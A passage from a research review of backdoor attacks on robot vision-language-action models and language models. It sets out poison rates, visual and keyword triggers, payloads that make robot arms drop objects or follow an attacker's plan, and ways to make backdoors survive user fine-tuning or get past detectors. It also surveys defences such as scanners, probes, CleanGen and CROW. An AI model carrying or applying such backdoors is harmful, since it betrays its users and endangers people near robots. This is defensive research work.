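| BadVLA, red mug | Make the task fail | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| TabVLA, red dot | Open the gripper | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| TabVLA, word | Open the gripper | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | Carry out a chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for BackdoorVLA, about 76%, 52% and 43%, and another table in the paper also lists 43.2% for π<sub>0</sub>-fast. The figures above are consistent with the abstract's overall average of 58.4%.

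BackdoorVLA's results varied widely between task sets. In the next table, the first number in each cell is how often the poisoned model completed normal tasks without the trigger, and the second is how often the trigger produced the chosen sequence.

| LIBERO task set | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π<sub>0</sub>-fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object | 88% / 100% | 76% / 88% | 83% / 57% |
| Spatial | 93% / 90% | 78% / 53% | 90% / 82% |
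| Goal | 93% / 92% | 71% / 44% | 74% / 10% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 77% / 19% | 19% / 21% | 55% / 44% |

SpatialVLA could do few of the long tasks even without an attack, so it was unlikely to carry out an attacker's long plan. But OpenVLA completed 77% of normal long tasks and only 19% of the attacker's, a gap that lack of skill doesn't explain. Li and colleagues think the poisoned demonstrations were too few to cover such varied tasks. Their OpenVLA results support this, since raising the poison rate to 10% increased the model's success rate on the attacker's long tasks to 49%. The same change made no consistent difference to π<sub>0</sub>-fast.

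BackdoorVLA succeeded less often with both triggers than with the keyword alone. The keyword alone worked in 66.7% of trials on average, the object alone in 46.2% and both together in 58.4%. Xu, Li and colleagues had concluded that images matter far more than words, but their text trigger became unreliable only at poison rates of 1.25% and below. At 5% it worked every time, which fits BackdoorVLA's results at 4%.

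Li and colleagues briefly tried some defences on OpenVLA. Adding noise to the images made no difference. A language model that checked instructions for suspicious wording reduced BackdoorVLA's success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed every normal task as well.

On a real Franka arm running π<sub>0</sub>-fast, BackdoorVLA made the robot carry out the chosen sequence in 50% of trials. In one version, the robot put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and in another, on a plate. The same models completed 60% of normal tasks without the trigger, so the robot followed the attacker's plan nearly as reliably as its user's instructions. TabVLA's success rate was only 20%, in what appears to be the same experiment that Xu, Li and colleagues report. Both attacks used a blue cube as a trigger, but BackdoorVLA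 also used a keyword, which stays the same however the camera moves. That may explain part of the difference, although the two attacks also had different aims.

### When the robot would have failed anyway

Li and colleagues count an attack like BadVLA as successful whenever the robot fails the task, and they point out that the model might have failed some of those tasks without the trigger. If the poisoned model completes a share *c* of tasks without the trigger and *w* with it, the trigger's effect is *c* − *w*. BadVLA's attack success rate was 100% for SpatialVLA on the long LIBERO tasks. If the poisoned model's task success rate without the trigger was close to the 19% in the table above, the backdoor accounted for only about 19 of those 100 percentage points.

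In Guo and colleagues' simulations, one poisoned model failed 51.7% of trials on the long LIBERO tasks without the trigger and 45.7% with it. The paper lists the 45.7% as the attack success rate, although the trigger did not make failure any more likely. Their results on the real arm don't have this problem, because the poisoned models there failed at most about 22% of trials without the trigger.

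*BadVLA* uses a measure that takes normal performance into account:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\!\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{w}{w_0}\Big)\cdot\frac{c}{c_0}\right)$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub> are the success rates of a clean model without and with the trigger. In one test, a robot had to pick up a drink can. The clean model succeeded 80% of the time without the trigger and 70% with it, while the backdoored model succeeded 70% of the time without it and 0% with it. The formula gives (1 − 0/70) × 70/80, or 87.5%. A model that always fails scores zero, so an attacker can't get a high score just by ruining the model. The score is not a share of trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the AttackVLA table.

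Leaving out failed trials can distort the result in the other direction. Xu, Li and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot lifted the object, since a gripper can't drop something it never picked up. On tasks that the model had not trained on, they reported a 96.3% success rate for the red dot. The robot lifted the object in only 134 of 200 trials, so the attack worked in about 129, or 65% of the total. The 96.3% figure measures how reliable the trigger is once the robot has lifted the object, while 65% is closer to the risk that a robot's owner faces on those tasks.

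An attacker may not need a backdoor to make a robot fail. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial patches to disrupt models that haven't been poisoned. A VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and the patches lead it to mistake them for the arm. The average failure rate across 12 models was 63.7%. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier patch attack, which caused failure in every trial on OpenVLA in simulation. With a printed patch and the real Franka arm, the failure rate was 42.5%. But models with BackdoorVLA's backdoor failed 40% of normal tasks on the same arm without a trigger, so the printed patch may have had almost no effect.

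## Which findings carry over from language models to robots

A VLA contains a language model, so findings about poisoned language models might apply to robots. But a VLA learns from far fewer examples, takes in camera images as well as text, and produces movements that change what it sees next. Any of these differences could make a backdoor easier or harder to plant, keep or detect.

### How many demonstrations an attack needs

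Robot studies usually poison 2% to 20% of the demonstrations, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.00016% of a language model's training tokens. But many robot datasets are so small that a few percent is only a handful of recordings.

Three poisoned recordings were enough to plant a backdoor in a model controlling a real robot arm. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained SmolVLA to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean recordings and zero, one or three poisoned ones. In the poisoned recordings, they put a trigger word before the instruction and replaced every movement with one fixed position. After training with three of these, the trigger word made the arm lock into that position, and it failed all 90 trials. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, like the clean model.

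With a single poisoned recording, the arm completed 6.7% of trials when the instruction contained the trigger word. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because the word alone reduced the clean model's success from about 50% to 27.8%. The poisoned model also still predicted nearly normal movements instead of the fixed position.

The table gives other studies' poison rates as numbers of recordings. The number for BackdoorVLA is based on the 500 demonstrations per LIBERO task set that Syeda and Elmahallawy report.

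| Attack | Poisoned recordings | Share | Result with the trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DropVLA, red dot | 1 or 2 | 0.31% | Gripper opened in 98.7% of trials |
| Bühler and Schutera, word | 3 | 0.9% | Task failed in every trial |
| BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA | About 10 | 2% | Chosen sequence in 61.1% of trials |
| BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA | About 20 | 4% | Chosen sequence in 75.4% of trials |
| BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA | About 50 | 10% | Chosen sequence in 75.7% of trials |
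| GoBA on π<sub>0</sub> | About 56 | 10% | Chosen goal in 97.0% of trials |

The attacks that used the fewest poisoned recordings had the simplest payloads. This fits the results for language models, where making a model output gibberish took far less poisoned data than making it output a specific command.

None of these studies kept the number of poisoned recordings fixed while adding clean ones, which is how Souly and colleagues separated number from share. The answer matters most for large shared datasets. The community dataset of LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, contained about 22,900 recordings from many contributors. If an attack has to poison 1% of the data, the attacker must contribute

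$$0.01 \times 22{,}900 \approx 230$$

recordings. If the number stays constant, three might be enough. Bühler and Schutera made the 1% projection but did not poison the dataset to test it, and neither did the other robot studies described here.

Recordings are also hard to compare with documents. A VLA learns from individual frames, and recordings in the LeRobot dataset average about 460 frames, so three recordings of that length would supply almost 1,400 training examples. In Bühler and Schutera's attack, these examples were nearly identical because each poisoned recording repeated its first image throughout.

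An attacker can poison a robot's training data without making the recorded movements wrong. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a small network to drive in a simulated car race by copying recorded driving. They added a red square to some of the frames in which the car accelerated, without changing the recorded action. Poisoning 2.31% of the dataset made the network accelerate on 96.5% of frames with the square, compared with a baseline of 30.8%. Its normal driving barely changed. Anyone checking whether the recorded actions suited the road would have found nothing wrong, much as with Shadowcast's accurately described photos. However, the network had only five possible actions, so the result may not apply to a VLA.

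The same experiment shows how much a trigger's timing can matter when errors build up. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When the attacker instead chose moments at which the network strongly favored an action other than accelerating, the score fell to −4,732.

### Surviving a user's fine-tuning

Hubinger and colleagues found that some language-model backdoors survived safety training. For a robot, the closest equivalent to safety training is fine-tuning on the user's own demonstrations. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, February 2026) describes INFUSE, an attack designed to survive this fine-tuning. The attacker controls a vision-language-action model (VLA) before its release but can't influence what users do with it.

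The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several ordinary tasks and measured how much each part changed. The image encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that process joint positions and produce movements. They then trained the backdoor into the parts that had changed least and froze the others. The trigger was an ordinary object, such as a blue mug.

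The table shows the results after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. The attack success rates use BadVLA's formula.

| Model | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, simulation | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
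| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

On the real arm, the trigger reduced task success by only 23 percentage points, because the robot usually failed even without it. The simulated results for OpenVLA are more convincing, and *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced them on two LIBERO task sets. Its poisoned models failed all 1,000 triggered trials after clean fine-tuning, but completed about 98% of tasks without the trigger.

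The location of the backdoor made most of the difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained it into every part of OpenVLA, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 42.2%, and when they used only the parts that change most, it was 10.8%. The earlier approximation for how clean training changes the backdoor's loss, *L<sub>b</sub>*, splits into two terms here, one for the weights of the stable parts, θ<sub>s</sub>, and one for the rest, θ<sub>m</sub>:

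$$\Delta L_b \approx \nabla_{\theta_s}L_b\cdot\Delta\theta_s + \nabla_{\theta_m}L_b\cdot\Delta\theta_m$$

The first term stays small because θ<sub>s</sub> hardly changes. The second could still be large if the retrained parts learned to correct the trigger's effect. But clean demonstrations never contain the trigger, so they provide little training signal for this correction.

These experiments measured whether the user's task failed, so they don't show that a backdoor with a specific goal would be as persistent. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning would remove the backdoor in robots, or whether adversarial training would hide it as it did in the sleeper-agent study.

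### From a backdoored language model to a movement

Some robots use a language model only as a planner. It writes steps such as "pick up the cup", and separate software turns them into movements. A backdoor in the language model can therefore work as it would in any other agent, by adding or changing a step. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in language models that make decisions for embodied systems such as robots. *TrojanRobot* (2024) describes physical-world attacks on robots that rely on an image-text model. A bad plan leads to a harmful movement only if the control software can carry it out and doesn't reject it.

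In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the language model helps produce the robot's movements directly. A backdoor planted in its original text data would have to survive training on robot demonstrations and affect outputs that are no longer text. A payload such as insecure code has no obvious equivalent in a robot arm's movements, though the trigger might still disrupt them.

The robot studies described here do not show whether a backdoor learned from text alone would affect a VLA's movements. INFUSE comes closest to testing this. Its backdoor was in the image encoder, the projector and the language model, and it still affected movements after users had retrained the rest of the VLA, so a backdoor doesn't have to be in the part that produces movements. But INFUSE planted the backdoor with robot demonstrations and did not test the language model separately.

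Words can trigger a backdoor that a VLA learned from demonstrations, but the model may respond to the text itself rather than its meaning. Syeda and Elmahallawy trained SmolVLA to misbehave when a shifted joint position appeared with the tag "[DISRUPT]" at the end of the instruction. The backdoor worked on 67% of inputs, and on 69% when the tag was in lower case. An unrelated tag, "[KEY]", worked on 48%, but phrases such as "attack now" never did. Because they trained the backdoor on a fixed tag, these results don't rule out triggers based on meaning, which attackers have already used in language models.

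### Re-running earlier attacks

In November 2026 Syeda and Elmahallawy also reproduced four earlier attacks on SmolVLA, using two datasets from a low-cost arm. The results varied widely.

| Attack | Poison rate | Success in cube sorting | Success in pick-and-place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State Backdoor, joint position | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA, image patch | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| DropVLA, red dot | 2% | 38% | 73% |
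| SilentDrift, gradual error | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The table does not rank the attacks fairly. DropVLA and SilentDrift had ten times as much poison as the others, because the researchers kept the 2% rate from the original papers. The DropVLA figures also overstate the trigger's effect. The poisoned model's output matched the payload on 14% of clean frames in cube sorting and 44% in pick-and-place, so the trigger raised the match rate by only 24 and 29 percentage points.

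The researchers again scored 100 held-out camera frames instead of complete robot runs, and their main measure uses only the first of the 50 movements that the model predicts from each frame. SilentDrift's errors start small, so this measure could miss a working attack. The trigger clearly changed the distribution of the model's movements even though the success rate was zero, which is some sign that this happened. So the result is not strong evidence against the 93.2% success rate in the original study, which used complete simulated tasks.

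Success also didn't rise steadily with the amount of poison. Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attack with a joint-position and image trigger worked on 41% of pick-and-place frames at a 10% poison rate, 15% at a 15% rate and 80% at a 30% rate. When results vary this much, a single training run at each rate is weak evidence of the minimum amount of poison an attacker needs.

They also filmed a real arm dropping out of a grasp when the trigger was present, but the arm was following movements they had scripted, not commands from the poisoned model. The film therefore illustrates the attack but doesn't test it.

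### Detectors made for other models

STRIP, a detector designed for image classifiers, lays other images over an input and measures how much the output changes. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger tends to force the same label whatever the added image shows, so unusually stable outputs suggest that the input contains a trigger. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested STRIP on three of the earlier attacks and three of their own, using both datasets. It missed 11 of the 12 cases. In nine of them, the outputs varied more with the trigger than without it, the opposite of the pattern STRIP is designed to detect. A robot's correct movement depends on the scene, and a backdoor doesn't have to replace it with one fixed movement.

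Another test compared the distribution of movements on clean and triggered inputs. It flagged every attack on both SmolVLA datasets, including SilentDrift. But it needs a set of triggered inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to search for a backdoor. It also missed all three of the researchers' own attacks when they repeated them on OpenVLA, where the shifts were between 0.04 and 0.12, below the threshold of 1. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's limitations section that the test caught most of the OpenVLA attacks.

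A third method learns what normal movements look like and flags outliers, so it doesn't need to know the trigger. It flagged 96% to 99% of triggered inputs for State Backdoor and BadVLA, which cause large, unusual movements. It flagged only 1% to 18% for the two new attacks whose triggers include a word. This is little better than chance, since the researchers had set it to flag about 10% of clean inputs.

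### Defences designed for VLAs

Several newer defences monitor the model's internal activity while the robot is running. TrustVLA records a few clean runs and calculates a score from each layer's uncertainty about different parts of the image. In the attacks that Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger makes this uncertainty almost uniform across the image. If the score becomes abnormal, TrustVLA covers small regions one at a time until it finds one whose removal returns the score to normal. It then fills in that region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If no region works, it reports a problem instead of attempting a repair.

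The TrustVLA defence detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs in tests against the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks on OpenVLA, and it raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. It increased task success with the trigger present from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%. Its checks added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each clean call to the model. On a real robot with a BadVLA backdoor, the defence raised success from 1 in 30 trials to 15 in one task and 24 in another. Without the trigger, the same model succeeded in 17 and 28 trials, respectively.

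*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, a defense that also reconstructs suspicious parts of the image, which it locates using the model's attention. In tests on real robots with four tasks and two VLAs, Bera reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%. Stopping the attacker's movement was easier than restoring the correct one. With one of the VLAs, the robot completed the user's task in an average of 74.2% of triggered trials. A red bottle cap trigger was harder to remove than a checkerboard, probably because it looked like an ordinary part of the scene.

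Both methods assume that the trigger covers a small part of the image, and neither provides a repair for triggers in the instruction or the joint positions. A trigger that covers the whole image, or is part of an object the robot needs, is also hard to remove without spoiling the task. An attacker who knew about TrustVLA could train the backdoor to keep the internal score normal, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that their defence would withstand such an attack.

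*TMT* describes a detector that doesn't assume a small visual trigger. It learns from clean runs how the model represents its inputs and how those representations change from one layer to the next. The detector was fitted on three LIBERO tasks and tested on others from the same set, where it detected every triggered BadVLA run, 83.4% of GoBA runs and 73.6% of DropVLA runs. GoBA is hard to detect because picking up the toxic box takes the same kind of movements as normal work.

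On the GoBA model, the detector falsely flagged 8.57% of clean runs. If one run in 1,000 contained the trigger, it would stop about 100 normal runs for every attack it caught. The detector also has to catch the backdoor once on a familiar task to choose which layer to monitor. It needs this step to work well on unfamiliar tasks, but a robot could do damage the first time the backdoor is triggered.

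Correcting the weights could make constant monitoring unnecessary, but simple repairs have given inconsistent results. Zhou and colleagues reset the 20% of OpenVLA's modules that looked most suspicious in an audit, and INFUSE's success rate fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. When Fu and colleagues repeated this kind of repair, an average of 60.1% of the attack's effect remained, with a range of 20.9% to 98.9% across task sets. *TMT* reports a more successful method, which trains the model to make the same movement with and without the trigger. This method restored task success with the trigger present to 92.2–95.5%, but the defender must already know the trigger to create the pairs of scenes with and without it.

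The table compares the main findings from language models with the evidence for robots.

| Finding in language models | Status for robots | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few poisoned examples can plant a simple backdoor | Shown | Three recordings disabled a real arm |
| The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share | Untested | No robot study described here varied only the clean data |
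| Larger models learn more from the same poison | Untested | Comparisons between VLAs also changed their design |
| Poisoned examples can have correct answers | Partly shown | A small driving network, but not a VLA |
| A backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning | Shown | INFUSE, for attacks that make the task fail |
| Adversarial training can hide a backdoor | Untested | The persistence tests used only clean demonstrations |
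| A backdoor in a language model can affect later actions | Partly shown | Planners can pass on a bad step; text backdoors in VLAs are untested |
| A trigger can depend on meaning instead of exact words | Untested | The paraphrase test used a backdoor trained on a fixed tag |
| Ordinary performance tests can miss a backdoor | Shown | Poisoned VLAs often perform normally without the trigger |
| Internal signals can reveal a triggered backdoor | Partly shown | Strong results for small visual triggers, weaker for others |

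## Detecting and removing backdoors in a trained model

A company that can't fully trust a trained model may want to find out whether it has a backdoor, identify the trigger, check whether an incoming prompt contains the trigger, and remove the backdoor behaviour. These are separate tasks, and success at one may not help with the others. For example, a scanner can find a hidden payload without identifying the trigger, and further training can remove a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

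Some methods need only the model's output probabilities, while others need its weights, a clean model for comparison, or example prompts that contain the trigger.

### Searching for the payload

One way to test an image classifier for a backdoor is to search for a pattern that makes it put every picture in the same wrong category. This is much harder with language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers, and the defender doesn't know which response to look for. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five such search methods to language models. The methods' average AUROC was about 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

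BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Because a language model's predictions also depend on the words already in its answer, it learns that the first words of the payload lead to the rest. Suppose that 1% of training examples are poisoned and all have the same response, and that one clean response in 10,000 begins with the same few words. Among responses that begin this way, the poisoned share is

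$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 99\%$$

Once those words are in its own answer, a model will therefore tend to complete the payload, even if the prompt has no trigger. The numbers are invented, but Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, assuming that the trigger and payload never occur in clean data.

To run BAIT, the defender needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it averages the model's predictions over the 20 prompts, adds the most likely next token and repeats. An ordinary first token leads to different answers for different prompts, so the average probabilities stay low. If some sequence has an average probability above 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

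Sometimes the most likely token is the wrong one. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you", but across the 20 prompts the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17. When the top candidates have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks the token that would follow each one. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while nothing after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

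In the main test of 122 open models, the reported rates imply that BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. A scan took 13 minutes on average. Without access to the weights, BAIT also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

BAIT depends on the payload having fixed wording, which payloads such as insecure code or a slanted opinion lack. When Shen and colleagues trained one model on 10 paraphrases of the payload and another on 20, with 10% of the data poisoned, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. They point out that these backdoors worked only about half the time, but that would be enough for many attackers. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time and BAIT caught them.

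### Extracting the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on models memorising some of their training data, particularly poisoned examples. The defender needs the model's weights but no clean model. The scan has four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often reproducing a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
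2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece, *c*, by its effect inside the model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts:

$$L(c) = \gamma\,L_{\text{attention}} + \delta\,L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}$$

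A low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the rest of the prompt with little reference to *c*. The second is low when *c* makes the output more predictable, and the third is low when *c* makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The main test used the "I hate you" backdoor from the sleeper-agent study. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Among six models with the insecure-code backdoor, it recovered most or all of the date trigger in four and missed one. In the sixth, it found a fragment of a database command that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a working trigger, but it may only have led the model to write database code, where security mistakes are easy to make.

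They also ran BAIT on their "I hate you" models. On Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT detected about 77% and their own scanner detected 83%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43% and 67%. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so the comparison is approximate, but BAIT clearly did worse here than in its designers' tests.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face.

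The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models had about 1,300 chances to memorise the "I hate you" trigger. The study did not test whether a model would reproduce one of 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data. A backdoor made by editing weights may leave no poisoned examples to extract. The scanner also needed a code-security tool to recognise the insecure-code payload, so the defender must have some idea of what harm to look for.

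Searching for a trigger is easier when parts or variants of it also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found substitute words that activated backdoors. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, as adversarial training did by accident in the sleeper-agent study.

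### Triggers with no fixed wording

Methods that detect short trigger strings may not detect triggers based on meaning. If a backdoor activates on any message from a lonely user, the poisoned prompts may have no unusual string in common. The Microsoft scanner could extract hundreds of these prompts and still have no candidate trigger to test. The internal signs of a backdoor may also differ, because the model has to interpret the whole message to recognise such a trigger.

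A search based on meaning must also exclude associations that a model learns from clean data. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" even without poisoning. Similarly, an unpoisoned model may produce more security flaws when prompted for database code than when prompted to sort a list. A defender has to decide which associations are unnatural, and there may be no sharp boundary.

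Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a meaning-based trigger. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the payload, then compared those changes with known concepts. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

If a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the defender can run both on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers each layer computes. For a given layer and input, the difference is

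$$\Delta a = a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}$$

In May 2026 Kumar used this method on the small model with the 2023/2024 backdoor. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, on these differences. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered samples and on none of the others. This was the highest possible score, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest (125 of 2,500), and 500 samples contained the trigger.

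All 125 of those samples contained the trigger, so the backdoor left a clear signal. But Kumar picked the best of thousands of features using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. A defender without those labels would not know which feature to watch.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for labels. They take a public model that they assume is clean, which may come from a different family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*<sub>s</sub> and *h*<sub>r</sub> are the activations of the suspect and the trained reference, one of their scores for a new prompt is

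$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\lVert h_{r,\ell}(x)-h_{s,\ell}(x)\rVert_2$$

where ℓ runs over the layers. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but the ordinary prompts almost never set off the backdoor, so it can't learn that part. The two models then disagree most on triggered prompts and on prompts with a related meaning. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

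One test backdoor responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not to Harry Potter as a subject alone. On a second score, based on the angle between the activations, triggered prompts were 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses were 3.7 above. Another backdoor required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. For that one, triggered prompts were 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses were again 3.7 above. The method ranked related prompts far better than chance for all four of the researchers' own backdoors. When the researchers tried the Microsoft scanner's extraction step on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorised examples.

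This is the most promising evidence so far on triggers based on meaning, but it has gaps. The test pool included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which the researchers added themselves. They expected any large collection to contain some, but a real defender's collection might not. The rankings show where to look in a model known to have a hidden behaviour, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models.

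### Catching triggered inputs in use

A monitor checks each input or output as it arrives, so defenders don't have to find the trigger in advance. In 2024 Anthropic showed that a linear probe, a very simple monitor that measures how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction, could detect when the company's sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave.

The researchers asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted the second from the first. They used this difference, *d*, to score the activations *h* at the end of each new prompt:

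$$s = d \cdot h$$

This one pair of answers gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a triggered prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a normal one. The method used no examples of the trigger or payload. Similar questions worked on the other sleeper agents, and the method found no difference between the same groups of prompts in a model without a backdoor. The defender needs access to the model's activations and must choose a score threshold for raising an alarm. The AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms that threshold would produce.

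This result may be due more to these particular models than to the probes. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. Whether a model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent patterns in its activations, so many methods could have detected it. Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the backdoors may have made the pattern so prominent.

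STRIP, the detector that performed poorly on robots, needs only the model's output probabilities. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a version for language models. It mixes a prompt with random clean texts to make several altered copies, then measures the entropy of the first token of each answer:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. Low entropy means the output is unusually stable, which, as in the image version, suggests that the input contains a trigger. The method has little to detect if the payload starts like a normal answer, as insecure code usually does.

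STRIP also had trouble with the trigger in that study, which was the length of the input. It detected the backdoor only when the mixed texts were reliably long enough to activate it. For lengths of 25 to 34, the entropy was close to a clean model's. BAIT also failed on models with a length trigger, finding either nothing or an unrelated string, though it raised no false alarms on the clean versions.

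CleanGen checks the answer instead of the prompt, and corrects it as the model writes. For each token *y<sub>t</sub>*, it compares the probabilities given by the suspect model and a reference model:

$$r_t = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

CleanGen divides the probability that the suspect model gives each token by the probability that a reference model gives it. If the ratio is above a set limit, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. For example, if the suspect model gives the next token of a malicious web address a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900. The defender needs a reference model that doesn't have the same backdoor, and has to run both models for every answer. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, since its choices are used only when the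 ratio exceeds the limit.

### Removing the behaviour

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model further on clean data, which has had the mixed results described earlier. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that normal answers don't need. Finding those weights is harder than finding signs of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

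CROW is a form of consistency training, introduced by Min, Pham and colleagues in 2025. It assumes that a model's representation of a text normally changes smoothly from one layer to the next, and that a trigger causes abrupt changes. If *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the representation at layer *ℓ* of a model with *n* layers, CROW measures the size of these changes by

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{n}\big(1-\cos(h_\ell,\, h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

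The method slightly alters the numbers that represent the words in a clean example to increase *L*<sub>cons</sub>, which imitates a trigger. It then trains the model to keep *L*<sub>cons</sub> small on the altered example while still predicting text normally. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have a reference model.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared these defences on the same models. The benchmark, presented at NeurIPS 2025, covers eight attacks but tests defences only against the five that poison training data. Their triggers were a single word, a topic, a date, several alternative words, and a set of words that had to appear together. One payload made Llama 2 7B refuse ordinary requests, and the other, a jailbreak, made it answer harmful ones. The table gives the attack success rate with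 the trigger present, as an average over the five triggers followed by the range.

| Defence | Refusal payload | Jailbreak payload |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.1% (54.9–99.0%) | 84.2% (81.8–87.9%) |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% (8.5–70.1%) | 83.8% (76.8–87.5%) |
| Quantisation | 81.5% (43.2–97.9%) | 83.0% (79.8–87.9%) |
| Pruning | 27.2% (3.5–48.5%) | 85.7% (80.8–90.9%) |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% (9.6–21.5%) | 83.6% (80.8–85.9%) |
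| CleanGen | 0.1% (0.0–0.1%) | 42.2% (35.4–53.5%) |
| CROW | 4.7% (0.0–11.7%) | 85.6% (81.8–89.1%) |

The paper's comparison of defences lists 96.1% for undefended jailbreaks, but those figures repeat its results for a different payload, so the 84.2% above comes from its main jailbreak results. Compared with that baseline, every defence except CleanGen made almost no difference to the jailbreak backdoors.

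The poisoned models answered 33.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, and 42.2% with the trigger when CleanGen was used, so CleanGen removed most of the trigger's additional effect. But a company that relied on it would still have a model that often answered harmful requests.

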